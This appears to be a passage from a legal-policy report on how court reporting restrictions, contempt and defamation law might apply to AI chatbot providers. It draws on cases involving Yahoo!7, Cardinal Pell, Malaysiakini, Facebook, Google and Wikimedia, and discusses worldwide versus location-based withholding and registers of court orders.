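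Starbuck also wants to use output from Google's own AI to prove "actual malice", which in American libel law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls the theory "sensational". The output also looks like weak evidence, because a model can generate false claims about its maker as easily as about Starbuck.

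A complaint is much better evidence that the company knew, provided an employee has read it. In the Munich case, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, by letter and by email. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and told them to use an online form, which they did. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar summary. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check began only when it received a complaint, since it had clearly received one. If the summary had instead described a defendant's criminal record, a jury trial could have started and finished in those eight days.

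## When have online companies been held liable for breaking these rules?

No court appears to have punished an AI company for breaking a reporting restriction. Older cases about news sites, social networks, Wikipedia and Google are therefore the best guide to how courts might treat an AI company. The outcomes of these cases vary widely. A judge in Melbourne fined a news site A$300,000 for one story. Google apparently paid nothing after it emailed out a murder suspect's suppressed name.

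### Findings of liability

In August 2016 Mataio Aleluia was on trial in Melbourne for murdering his girlfriend, Brittany Harvie. During the first week, Krystal Johnson, a Sydney reporter for the news site Yahoo!7, published a story about the case. It included a Facebook post that the jury didn't know about, according to iMediaEthics' *Australia's Yahoo7 Fined $300k for Article that led to Murder Mistrial*. The judge discharged the jury, and a new jury found Aleluia guilty at a retrial.

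Yahoo!7 and Johnson were charged with sub judice contempt, which in Victoria is judge-made law. The law firm Duncan Cotterill explains that the story had to have "a real and definite tendency" to prejudice the trial. The prosecution didn't have to prove that any juror had read it or that anyone meant to interfere. The Victorian test is probably easier to satisfy than the UK test of a substantial risk of serious prejudice.

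Duncan Cotterill says the material was suppressed, but the Supreme Court of Victoria said only that it was prejudicial and that nobody had presented it to the jury. So an AI system that checked a list of suppression orders might have found nothing about this trial.

Nobody disputed that the story was prejudicial. Johnson apologised and said she had forgotten she was writing about a trial. She had found her information online and bypassed the sub-editors because they were busy. Justice Lex Lasry said her explanation "strains credibility", according to InDaily's *Journalist “forgot” she was reporting on trial* (2016).

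Yahoo!7 was itself at fault because its reporter, Johnson, could publish without consulting an editor or a lawyer, although editors were supposed to approve stories and lawyers were available. Justice John Dixon, who decided the contempt case, criticised the company for this. He also noted there was no evidence that staff would follow the stricter checks it had since introduced. He accused the company of putting profit ahead of oversight, according to The Star's *Yahoo fined after news story aborts Australia murder trial* (2017).

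Justice John Dixon fined Yahoo!7 A$300,000 (about US$230,000 at the time) for contempt of court, and Johnson promised two years' good behaviour, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Justice John Dixon convicts Yahoo!7 of contempt of court* (2017). The story had been online for four days when Yahoo!7 removed it, after learning that the jury had been discharged and could no longer decide the case.

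A chatbot with retrieval could easily make Johnson's mistake by adding personal material from the internet to an account of the trial without information about which parts the jury has heard. Yahoo!7 at least employed people who could have stopped the story. Few people look up an obscure defendant during his trial, and a juror has more reason to do so than most, so a chatbot's answer may reach a juror even if only one user sees it.

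Leaving out a name may not be enough when a court has made a suppression order. In June 2021, Justice Dixon penalised The Herald & Weekly Times and other media companies for contempt of court (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2021). They had broken an order against reporting Cardinal George Pell's conviction for child sexual abuse, a conviction that Australia's highest court later overturned. Their reports didn't name him, but told readers that a court had convicted somebody very prominent and that the media couldn't say who. A chatbot that withholds a name but adds that foreign newspapers have printed it could be making the same mistake.

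Malaysia's highest court has gone further and punished a news site, Malaysiakini, for its readers' comments. In 2020 the site reported that the chief justice had ordered all courts to resume full operation after a pandemic lockdown. Subscribers posted comments implying that the chief justice was corrupt. The comments stayed up for three days, and about 20,000 people a day could see them.

In the Federal Court of Malaysia's *Peguam Negara Malaysia v. Mkini Dotcom Sdn Bhd & Anor* (2021), the alleged contempt was an attack on the judiciary, and no trial was at risk. England abolished that kind of contempt in 2013. The case still matters to AI companies because of how the judges treated a company that said it hadn't known about the attack.

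Malaysiakini argued that it received 2,000 comments a day and couldn't check them all in advance. It relied on a filter for foul language, reports from readers, and terms and conditions that banned abuse. Its editors removed the comments at issue the same day the police told it about them. It also argued that an industry code required it to act only when someone complained.

Most of the judges rejected all of this. Malaysian law presumes that the named owner, host or editor of an online publication helped to publish its contents, unless they show otherwise. None of the ten editors on Malaysiakini's 65-person editorial team had denied seeing the comments, so the judges inferred that at least one of the editors had seen them.

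The judges also held that the site needed a system that could find and quickly remove offensive comments, because a complaint might never come. Malaysiakini had chosen how to run its platform and had built a filter that caught rude words but not offensive ideas. The judges thought it should have expected trouble because, on the same day, it had reported a former chief minister's acquittal on 46 corruption and money-laundering charges after prosecutors dropped them. The court fined the company RM500,000 but cleared its editor-in-chief.

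Justice Nallini Pathmanathan dissented. She would have held a site responsible for a reader's comment only if it actually knew what the comment said and failed to remove it within a reasonable time. She thought that punishing companies for what they ought to have known would lead them to delete lawful comments to be safe, and would make a site liable as soon as a comment appeared, before its staff could act on it.

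If other courts followed the majority, a chatbot provider could not rely on a warning in its terms of service and a button for reporting bad answers. The provider also has more control over its model than Malaysiakini had over its subscribers. But the argument about volume is much stronger for a chatbot. If Malaysiakini's 65 staff had shared the work, each would have had about 31 comments a day to read, whereas a popular chatbot can give millions of answers. A court would also struggle to infer that an employee had seen an answer that appeared only on one user's screen.

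### Orders to remove

In June 2019 an Irish jury convicted two boys, known as Boy A and Boy B, of murdering 14-year-old Ana Kriégel. The Children Act 2001 and an order by the trial judge made it an offence to identify them. Facebook and Twitter users posted photographs of them anyway, and some identified an innocent boy by mistake.

On 19 June another judge, Michael White, ordered the two companies to prevent any further publication of identifying material, and they had to answer an allegation of contempt. The next day they persuaded him to narrow the order, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook argues it cannot be held in contempt of court*. After that, they had to remove material only once they knew about it or somebody had pointed it out.

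The companies had argued that they couldn't stop every post, and that they couldn't watch for the boys' names because they didn't know them. Facebook had begun using software that gives a known photograph a digital fingerprint and blocks later uploads of it. But a Facebook manager told the court that the software could reliably catch only identical copies, so an altered version might get through.

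Facebook also denied that it could be in contempt, saying it was "not a publisher of user-generated content". White never had to rule on this. In November the prosecution's lawyer told him that only a few isolated posts had appeared since July and that the companies had dealt with them quickly, according to RTÉ's *Contempt proceedings against Facebook and Twitter struck out*. White ended the injunction and struck out the contempt case with the prosecution's agreement.

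Boy A's lawyers were less satisfied. They said alarming posts were still appearing, including one on Facebook on 13 November, and were distressing his family. The police had investigated individual users, and prosecutors were considering whether to charge some of them.

Only part of Facebook's argument would help a model provider. A provider may not know a protected child's name either, and a court that supplies the name for a filter has to trust more people to keep it secret. But Facebook could blame its users for the posts, whereas a provider's own system writes its answers. Fingerprints would also help little, because a chatbot can identify a boy by describing his school and family in a new sentence.

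India's Supreme Court has dealt with Wikipedia twice, with opposite results. In September 2024 it ordered Wikipedia to remove the name and photograph of a woman raped and murdered at a Kolkata hospital, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court orders Wikipedia to remove name and photo of victim* (2024). In August the judges had told social and electronic media to remove all such references to her.

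The other dispute began with a civil lawsuit in which the news agency ANI accused the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, of defamation. A Delhi judge ordered the foundation to disclose details of three people whom ANI described as Wikipedia administrators. A Wikipedia article about the lawsuit then described that order as censorship and repeated remarks the judge had reportedly made. In October 2024 two appeal judges decided that the article and a related discussion page appeared to violate the sub judice principle, and gave the foundation 36 hours to delete both.

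Wikimedia said it hadn't created the pages but would obey an order to remove them. It then appealed, arguing that it was only an intermediary and that the appeal judges hadn't explained how the pages endangered the case.

In *Wikimedia Foundation Inc vs Ani Media Private Limited*, the Supreme Court of India overturned the order in May 2025 as disproportionate. Under an earlier Indian ruling, a court may postpone publication only if there is a real and substantial risk to a fair trial or the administration of justice. The postponement must also be necessary and last for a limited time. The judges added that courts should welcome debate about pending cases, and that "it is not the duty of the court to tell the media" what to delete. They declined to decide whether Wikimedia was an intermediary because the answer might affect ANI's lawsuit.

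The two decisions can be reconciled because the first protected a victim's identity, while the order in the ANI case mostly protected judges from criticism in a civil dispute that no jury would hear. A provider therefore has reason to check the purpose of any removal order it receives. Obeying first and appealing afterwards is safe for the company, but readers lose access to the material in the meantime, and Wikimedia took almost seven months to get the ANI order overturned.

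### Breaches without a penalty

Google's 2018 email is the closest of these cases to an AI answer, because software compiled it and no reporter or user chose to name the defendant. On Monday 10 December, a 26-year-old man appeared in court in Auckland, accused of murdering the British backpacker Grace Millane, and received interim name suppression. Shortly after midnight, Google emailed subscribers a list of popular searches in New Zealand, with the man's name in the subject line (Manhire, 2018, *NZ courts banned naming Grace Millane’s accused killer*).

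Google said its system screened out inappropriate material, such as adult content, and required each popular search to have an associated news story, according to RNZ's *Google taking measures after Millane murder-accused named* (2018). The news story requirement might stop baseless gossip, but it works badly for a suppressed name. Foreign outlets had published the man's name, so there was a news story to match the search. At least seven English newspapers named him, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Barristers concerned over name suppression breaches*.

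Google said in its defence that nobody had sent it the order before the email went out. It received a copy from the man's lawyers three days later, on 14 December. Andrew Little, then the justice minister, replied that Google had to respect an order from the moment a court made it, according to Newshub's *Grace Millane*. Breaching the order was a crime that carried up to six months in prison, but there is no report that anyone prosecuted Google.

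Little met Google's representatives that month and suggested that the company hold back automated emails about court cases until a person had checked for orders. In July 2019 he said Google had told him it didn't plan to change anything, according to The Spinoff's *Little pledges to take on Google after inaction over Grace Millane breach* (2019). He wrote an opinion piece accusing the company of recklessness, and said the government had taken legal advice.

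Google apologised a day later. In its letter, which appears in The Spinoff's *Google U-turns, apologises after standoff over Grace Millane suppression breach* (2019), it blamed a "miscommunication". Google said it had blocked the man's name from later emails as soon as it learned of the problem, had reviewed its email systems, and had given the courts a link to its online form for reporting orders. It also suspended its emails about popular New Zealand searches, nearly seven months after the breach. It did so under political pressure, without a court order.

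The online form might not have prevented the original email, which went out within hours of the court hearing. A chatbot that relied on courts to report their orders could also miss a new order on the first night, when people are often most curious about the case. Little's proposed manual check would probably have caught the email, but it suits a newsletter far better than a chatbot, whose users expect an answer in seconds.

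A penalty would also have done little to keep the man's name secret. Fewer than 200 people received the email, while people searched for his name on Google more than 100,000 times in the first few days. Most of the exposure probably came from foreign news sites and social media.

In another New Zealand case, Google refused to remove search results about the first trial of Zarn Tarapata, on territorial grounds that the next section discusses. A chatbot could make the usual danger of old trial reports worse, because it may state the earlier verdict in its first sentence, whereas a search engine gives a juror at a later trial links to open.

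### Recent orders against AI companies

Courts have started to issue orders against AI companies, though for other harms. In the Munich case about AI Overviews, LG München I banned Google from repeating most of the claims about the publishing house, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court did so even though Google argued there was no danger of repetition, because its system now produced a different summary that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with another company. A model that has stopped making a claim can start again after an update, so correcting its answer gives less assurance that the claim won't reappear than deleting an article does.

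Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they show, but the Munich judges held Google directly responsible. If courts applied that approach to reporting restrictions, providers would find it much harder to argue that they could wait for a complaint before acting.

In March 2026, a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The court went further than the Irish judge, who had given up on requiring Facebook to prevent posts, because its users wrote them. The Dutch order requires prevention, and it binds the company whose system makes the images. A court could take a similar approach to a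 chatbot that kept identifying a child defendant. The provider would find that order harder to follow, because a child defendant's name is harder to recognise than a sexual image often is.

Social networks can also be penalised for complying with an order only in part. In 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal penalised X for disobeying an order to remove an intimate image of a woman. Horwitz reported for Reuters that X had blocked the image by location instead of removing it.

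### Authorship, notice and speed

Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether the company wrote the material itself. Yahoo!7 employed the reporter who wrote its story, and it was liable before anyone complained. It was fined even though it removed the story, as was the British newspaper that took down a prejudicial photograph within hours. In the Irish case, users wrote the material, and the judge was content for the companies to remove it after notice. The Malaysian majority was stricter about readers' comments, but it relied partly on a local statute and was willing to assume that an editor had seen them.

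Fast removal seems to matter most when the harm grows with each new reader. Taking down a photograph of Boy A after an hour protects him from everyone who would have seen it later, but taking down a story does nothing for a trial if the judge has already discharged the jury because of it. For a chatbot, removal means changing what it tells the next user, since the last one has already read the answer. That change could still do a lot to protect a child's anonymity, but it would do little for a trial if the last user was a juror.

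Google's email doesn't fit the pattern, because Google's own software composed it. That made Google seem more like Yahoo!7 than Facebook, yet it wasn't penalized. Perhaps that was because it hadn't received the order, or because so few people got the email. It may also be hard for New Zealand to prosecute a company whose search business is run from the United States. Yahoo!7 had a newsroom in Sydney and Malaysiakini was a Malaysian company, so local presence could explain their fines about as well as authorship does. A handful of cases can't settle which mattered more, and these probably aren't typical, since there is usually no judgment when a company quietly removes something after a phone call from the police.

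A model provider resembles Yahoo!7 in that its own system writes the words, and Google in that it may have no employee who knows about the order. A prosecutor who wanted a strong first case could rule out a claim of ignorance by emailing the order to the company's local office, waiting a week, and then asking the chatbot for the suppressed name.

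## Should a restriction apply only where the user is, or everywhere?

A provider that receives a suppression order from an Auckland court could withhold the suppressed name from users in New Zealand or from everyone. Newspapers rarely faced this choice in print, because most of their readers lived in one country. A chatbot serves Auckland and Chicago from the same system, and Chicago newspapers may have published a name that is suppressed in Auckland.

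Suppose the order protects a man accused of fraud, and a Chicago newspaper has lawfully printed his name. The provider could withhold the name worldwide, withhold it only from users who appear to be in New Zealand (a location-based restriction), give it to everyone until served with a valid order, or never withhold it.

### The four policies compared

| Policy | Leaks into the country concerned | Lawful speech lost abroad | Equal treatment of users | Legal risk to the provider |
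|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold worldwide | Fewest | Most | Everyone gets the same answer | Lowest in the country concerned, but some in the United States |
| Withhold only in the country concerned | Some, through people who hide their location or hear the name from abroad | Almost none | People nearest the case learn least | Low, if courts accept imperfect blocking |
| Withhold only after a valid order arrives | Many, including every breach of an automatic rule | Depends on how widely the provider then withholds | People who ask early get the name, and later ones may not | Moderate, and higher for automatic rules |
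| Never withhold | Most | None | Everyone gets the same answer | Highest wherever the provider has staff or assets |

Waiting for an order makes sense when a judge has to make one, but it doesn't work for restrictions that apply automatically. Nobody sends out an order when a 15-year-old appears in an English youth court, so a provider that waited for one would go on naming the child.

In *Enforcement in the online age*, Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission recommends that companies carrying other people's material be exempt from liability until they have received a court order and had time to comply. It reasons that these companies often can't tell from the material itself that it is unlawful. A chatbot provider has the same difficulty but might not count as a carrier of other people's material.

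Location-based restrictions treat users unequally, since a woman in Auckland would learn less about a trial in her own city than a man in Chicago would. The Victorian commission notes the same unfairness among publishers, because local media must stay silent about a local trial while foreign websites report it to local readers. But a restriction that protects a jury is meant to limit what people in Auckland learn, because the jurors will come from there. Online services also already varied by country. Goldman (2017), in *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court's Delisting Order*, observed that most internet companies ran localised versions of their services, so there was no longer a single internet.

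Never withholding restricted information is the easiest policy to run, and a provider with no office, staff or money in New Zealand might never pay a penalty for it. Google refused on similar grounds in the Tarapata case, because its search engine is run from the United States.

### How far court orders reach

Two 2019 rulings from the EU's Court of Justice leave European courts free to choose whether a restriction applies locally or worldwide. The earlier case began when the CNIL, France's data protection authority, objected that Google removed links from searches for a person's name only on the European versions of its search engine. Google later offered to block the links for anyone searching from the person's own country, whichever version they used. The CNIL wanted the links removed from every version worldwide, and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

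In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law required Google to remove search links throughout the EU, but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links, or at least seriously discourage them. That standard allows blocking that a determined user can get around. The judges accepted that worldwide removal would protect people fully, because a search made outside the EU can have "immediate and substantial effects" on someone inside it. EU lawmakers could therefore have required it, but they hadn't, and many countries don't recognise a right to have links removed or balance it differently against freedom of information. The judges added that EU law doesn't forbid worldwide removal either, so a national court or regulator may still order it after weighing the rights involved.

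Nine days later the court considered Facebook comments about an Austrian Green politician. *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) allows a national court to order the removal of illegal comments worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order can cover identical comments and, in some circumstances, equivalent ones. Facebook and digital rights groups called "equivalent" content a vague concept, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Whether an order covers equivalent content matters for chatbots, because a chatbot barred only from repeating one exact sentence could still name the person in another.

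Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld a worldwide order in 2017. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Canada*, describes how Equustek accused another company, Datalink, of selling counterfeit versions of its product. Datalink ignored several court orders, and whenever Google blocked one of its pages, Datalink moved the content to a new one. A British Columbia court then ordered Google to stop showing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world, and the Supreme Court upheld the order seven to two. The dissenters thought the order was effectively permanent, would need continuing supervision, and was unnecessary because Equustek had other remedies.

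Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, according to SCL's *Global Orders and Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*, so a block limited to Canada would not have prevented most of the harm. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a jury trial, because jurors in Vancouver can be influenced only by reports that reach them there. The majority also stressed that the case concerned the unlawful sale of goods and not, on its face, the removal of protected speech, whereas a report that names a defendant is much closer to protected speech.

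The Canadian judges told Google it could ask for changes if the order required it to break another country's law. Google went to a federal court in California, where Judge Edward Davila temporarily blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in November 2017. Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court's Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017) reports that he relied on Section 230. CircleID's *Google Can, at Least for Now, Disregard Canadian Court Deindexing* (2017) quotes his view that the order "threatens free speech on the global internet". A chatbot provider might not be able to rely on Section 230 in the same way.

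Google took Davila's ruling back to British Columbia, but a judge there refused to change the order. The judge reasoned, in a passage Proskauer quotes, that limiting a company's rights is not the same as requiring it to break the law. This helps explain how one country's restriction can spread. US law allowed Google to show Datalink's websites but didn't require it to, so Google could satisfy both countries by hiding the sites everywhere. A chatbot provider can likewise usually satisfy every country's law by withholding a name from everyone, and a cautious company will be tempted to do that even if no court has asked it to.

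In 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner tried and failed to get a worldwide block on footage of a stabbing. On 15 April, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. *Global content orders* (2024) recounts that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok worked with the Commissioner to remove the footage. Meta removed it after a formal notice. X blocked 65 posts for users in Australia but left them up for everyone else. The Commissioner objected that many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country, and asked a court to make X hide the posts from all users.

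In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia had to interpret a law that required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep a video from people in Australia. Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary order in April but refused to extend it in May. He agreed that "people in Australia" included those who used VPNs, and he thought X could easily have justified deleting the posts if it had wanted to. But he did not think it reasonable to force X to do so, because an Australian official would then be deciding what people all over the world could see. Experts on US law agreed that no American court would enforce such an order, and the video was also available on other platforms.

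The court then allowed two American free-speech groups to join the case, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court* notes that the Commissioner dropped the case. Kennett's ruling was preliminary and concerned violent footage, but it is encouraging for a provider that uses location-based restrictions. X had blocked the posts in Australia, and Kennett did not accept that a worldwide block was justified because some Australians could still see them.

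### The Pell verdict

An Australian court restricted reporting of the case against Cardinal George Pell nationwide, but media outside the country ignored the restriction. Pell, a former Vatican treasurer, faced two trials in Melbourne for child sexual abuse, the first over alleged abuse at St Patrick's Cathedral and the second over alleged abuse at a swimming pool in Ballarat. In June 2018 Chief Judge Peter Kidd banned reports of both trials so that jurors in the second wouldn't hear about the first. The ban on reporting the first trial was to last until the verdict in the second.

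News organisations accepted that Victoria needed an order but asked Kidd to limit it to that state. He extended it to the whole country and to any website "accessible within Australia", as recorded in the Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Queen v The Herald & Weekly Times Pty Ltd & Ors* (2020). Read literally, those words covered the website of almost every newspaper in the world.

The jury in the cathedral trial found Pell guilty at 3:44 pm on 11 December 2018. The Daily Beast, an American news site, had reported the verdict by 9:43 the next morning, and at least 17 foreign articles were online by 6 am on 13 December. Some foreign outlets tried to respect the order. *The Fight for and Against Australian Secrecy* describes one site that tried to block Australian readers, and says that The New York Times printed the news in its American editions but did not publish it online. The Age, a Melbourne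 newspaper, reported that one foreign site was blocked but that other sites had republished its content.

No Australian company published a straightforward report of the convictions, according to National Catholic Reporter's *12 Australian media companies fined for breaking Pell order*. But from the evening of 12 December, many revealed part of the story while complaining about the secrecy. The Herald Sun printed the word "CENSORED" across a black front page. A presenter on the Sydney radio station 2GB said he couldn't name the man, then encouraged listeners to search Google and suggested what to look for. On 14 December, media companies asked Kidd to lift the order because "the genie was out of the bottle", but he refused. The order ended on 26 February 2019, after prosecutors dropped the second case.

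Prosecutors then charged Australian companies and journalists with contempt. The publishers argued that nobody had proved their audiences could have found Pell's name by searching. Justice John Dixon rejected this in December 2020 because, as in the Yahoo!7 case, a tendency to interfere with justice was enough for contempt. He added that a person who later joined the swimming pool jury might remember the coverage and "join the dots".

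In February 2021, 12 companies pleaded guilty to breaching the order, and prosecutors dropped the charges against individuals. The companies admitted 21 charges, down from more than 100, according to SBS's *Media companies fined more than $1 million*. They also apologised to Kidd and agreed to pay A$650,000 in costs. In June, Dixon fined them A$1.1 million in total (Paul, 2021, *Australian media fined $840,000 for gag order breach*). He rejected their claim that they had made an honest mistake about what the order allowed, according to The Tablet's *Australian media companies fined over Pell*, and singled out The Age and news.com.au for deliberately taking a risk. By then Australia's High Court had overturned Pell's convictions, after he had spent 13 months in prison.

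All 12 companies in the Pell case were Australian, although foreign outlets had named him and the Australian ones hadn't. Local presence seems to have mattered more than who published the name. The blog journlaw similarly complains that courts can more easily punish a newspaper with a few thousand readers than the millions of social media users who may commit the same breach.

In an earlier Victorian order, made in 2014, Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth suppressed the names of Southeast Asian leaders and officials mentioned in a bribery case, to protect Australia's foreign relations. WikiLeaks published the order, including 17 names, and foreign media repeated them. Hollingworth lifted the order, although mainstream Australian media had obeyed it, according to infonews.ca's *Pell's trial draws attention to court suppression orders*.

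The difference is probably due to where the harm would occur. Reports in Jakarta could damage Australia's relations with Indonesia even if no Australian read them. Reports about Pell could harm his second trial only if they reached potential jurors in Melbourne. A location-based restriction could therefore do some good in Pell's case, but very little in Hollingworth's.

### The Victorian test of reasonable care

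The Victorian Law Reform Commission has proposed a rule for when Victoria should punish people who publish from elsewhere. It would cover publishers who did a significant part of the work in Victoria, such as writing or uploading the material, and those who intended to cause harm there and succeeded. The part most relevant to AI companies would cover publishers who knew of a significant risk that the material would circulate in Victoria and defeat the restriction's purpose, but didn't take reasonably available steps to limit that circulation.

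The commission chose the word "significant" because almost anything online creates a substantial risk that a handful of Victorians will read it, so a lower threshold would have covered nearly every foreign website. It did not want to restrict a foreign blogger with few Australian readers. A larger publisher could protect itself by blocking Victorian readers or by publishing the story only in print, for sale outside Australia. A search engine could remove the result from just its Australian version. The commission knew that people can evade these measures, but thought the measures balanced everyone's rights better than a wider ban would.

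Under this rule, The Daily Beast would probably have been safe if it had blocked Victorian readers properly, even though other sites copied its article. The New York Times printed the news only in its American editions, which is almost exactly what the commission had in mind.

The test suits chatbots quite well because a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user and could leave the name out of its answers to users in Melbourne. A newspaper puts one article online for the whole world and then has to block readers where the restriction applies. A court might therefore expect more from a chatbot provider than from a newspaper. The next section covers how accurately providers can locate their users.

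The weakness is again that a provider could escape liability by knowing as little as possible about Victorian trials. The commission partly addressed this by proposing that Victorian courts automatically notify Google of every suppression order, and the courts could send the same notices to AI companies. The commission also expected prosecutions of foreign publishers to be rare, since few trials in Victoria interest anyone overseas.

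### Resistance from the United States

American law gives some protection to a US provider that ignores a foreign order. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010, after foreign libel judgments had alarmed American writers. Under the Act, a US court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as US law does, or the defendant would also have lost under US law. The Act sets further conditions, including one based on Section 230. If Wayne Wright sued xAI in Auckland over Grok's false accusation and won, he would have to meet these conditions before an American court would help him collect the money.

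The Act is less useful against reporting restrictions because it covers defamation and similar claims, not fines for correctly naming a defendant. US courts generally refuse to enforce foreign criminal fines anyway, under an older, separate rule that courts don't carry out other countries' penal laws. Neither rule applies outside the United States, so neither would protect a provider's employees in Auckland or stop a New Zealand court from taking money from the provider's local bank account.

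How an order arrives can also matter. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida found that the video platform Rumble didn't have to obey a Brazilian Supreme Court justice's orders in the United States, because nobody had delivered them through the channels that treaties require. A provider that promised to obey every valid order could likewise decide that it didn't have to obey an order emailed by a court in Melbourne. Formal delivery can take months, and 17 articles were already online by 6 am on the second day after the Pell verdict.

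Since 2025, US officials have also discouraged companies from obeying foreign speech rules voluntarily. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Google's parent company, in a letter that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could break US consumer protection law. He was also concerned that companies might censor Americans to simplify compliance, even where the foreign government hadn't required it. That concern applies to a provider that withholds a suppressed name worldwide because one rule is cheaper to run than 50.

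Ferguson's warning makes worldwide withholding less safe than it looked after the Canadian case. But his legal theory has obvious weaknesses. A company that tells its users it follows foreign reporting restrictions isn't deceiving them. It could also argue that the First Amendment protects its decision to leave out a name, much as it protects a newspaper's decision to do so.

Other measures target foreign officials and governments. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. It used them that December against five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. A bill in Congress, the No Censors on our Shores Act, would write a similar policy into law. A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, proposed letting people sue foreign governments that try to censor them, though federal law on foreign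 state immunity would be a serious obstacle.

These measures mainly responded to online safety laws and orders against social media accounts, and none seems to have been written with court reporting in mind. But a judge who ordered an American company to suppress a name for users worldwide would be doing roughly what they condemn. An order limited to users in the judge's own country would be much harder to describe as censoring Americans.

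### Should there be one rule for everyone?

The best argument for withholding names worldwide is that it protects children. Suppose a 15-year-old in Leeds is accused of a stabbing. A chatbot refuses to name him to users in England but names him to his cousin in Boston, who posts the name in a family group chat. By evening his whole school knows, and that can't be undone. One careless user abroad is enough to defeat the restriction. Few people in Boston really need to know the boy's name, and they could still read about the crime, the evidence and the sentence.

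Withholding the name in Boston often achieves little, because the cousin could have read it in a newspaper there. But if the chatbot worked out the name by combining local reports, it may not have appeared in any newspaper, and withholding it prevents the only disclosure. Withholding the name also matters more in obscure cases, which foreign newspapers ignore and which involve most protected children.

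The main argument against a worldwide rule is that the strictest country would decide what everyone may read. EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) warned of a "race to the bottom", in which countries with weak protection for speech would copy the Canadian order and in effect control what everyone else sees online. If a provider took the strictest rule on each point from London, New York, Paris and Berlin and applied it to every arrest, it would withhold the name, the record, the confession and the text of the charges, even from a New Yorker asking about a case in New York.

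A provider could avoid the worst of this by applying each country's restrictions only to that country's cases, so that New Yorkers could read freely about New York cases. But under that rule, they would have had to wait 11 weeks to learn from a chatbot that a jury had convicted one of the most senior officials in the Catholic Church. Catholics all over the world had good reason to want that information, and hardly any of them could have served on a Melbourne jury.

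Tomlinson gives the best reply to the fear of a race to the bottom. Courts in China or Iran can already issue worldwide orders, and they will do so whatever Canadian judges decide, so a Canadian court gains nothing by denying a deserving claimant an effective remedy. This argument is persuasive for a court, which has to decide the case in front of it, but less so for a provider, which has to deal with every government at once. If a provider withholds a name worldwide for a judge in Auckland, officials elsewhere will ask why it doesn't apply their orders worldwide too. Some of those orders will be political censorship, which a later section discusses.

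A provider could answer those officials that a restriction's reach should depend on its purpose. It could withhold the names of accused children and sexual offence complainants everywhere, because a leak from any country could harm them for life. It could apply restrictions that protect a jury only in the places the jurors might come from, and only until the trial ends. According to Tomlinson, the law professor Michael Geist worried after the Canadian ruling that companies would pick and choose which orders to follow. This policy would have them do that, but the provider would at least be choosing for a reason it can state publicly and apply to every country, including its own.

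## How would a model know about a restriction and keep to it?

A provider that decided to follow reporting restrictions would have to know that a restriction exists, what it covers and when it ends, and sometimes where the user is. It would also need software that withholds restricted facts without blocking too many lawful answers. Most courts don't publish a complete list of their orders. Even a complete list would leave out restrictions that start automatically with an arrest or stop on a child's eighteenth birthday.

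### Who keeps a list of orders?

Scotland comes closest to having a public register. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service has a public web page, *Orders and Directions made under Section 4(2) and or Section 11*, that gives the name of each case, the court and a date. The entries don't show what people may not publish or when the ban ends. Many of the civil cases appear under initials, so a model couldn't identify the protected person from an entry such as "AD v Glasgow City Council". The Service keeps a separate list of orders that protect children. Court rules also require clerks to send each postponement order to anyone who has joined an official mailing list, and an AI company could ask to join.

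Some Scottish orders are no longer listed individually. Since 21 February 2026, people have had to assume that reporting is postponed from the time a court ballots a jury until the jurors are sworn in. Anyone who is unsure should contact the court, using the phone and fax numbers on the page. That may work for a reporter checking one story, but not for a chatbot that has to answer a user right away.

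England and Wales have no equivalent. In March 2014 the Law Commission recommended putting every postponement order on one public website, with email alerts for subscribers. According to 5RB's *Law Commission recommends online reporting restriction database*, the public would have seen only the case name and any fixed expiry date. Only paying subscribers would have seen the terms, because a public copy of an order could reveal the information it was meant to restrict. The government welcomed the idea and promised to consider it when replacing its computer systems. In 2022 a committee of MPs recommended a single portal for lists, results, documents and reporting restrictions, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament.

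A private company, Courtsdesk, built part of what the MPs wanted. From 2020 it took the magistrates' court listings that journalists already received and made them searchable, and it reported more than 1,500 journalist users. The government then cut it off and told it to delete its archive. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told MPs in February 2026 that Courtsdesk had broken its agreement by passing data from at least 700 cases to an AI company, according to Hansard (2026). The data potentially included the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims. Sackman contrasted the AI company with accredited journalists, who have their own codes and are expected to follow reporting restrictions. The company had been using AI to experiment with removing unneeded information about victims, according to Parsonson (2026), in *What are they trying to hide?*

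A court may expect AI providers to obey restrictions as journalists do, while the government hesitates to give them the records journalists use. *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (Leahy, 2026) reports that government lawyers asked Courtsdesk on 18 February to hold off on the deletion. The law firm Wiggin reported that the ministry was looking for a way to let the service resume.

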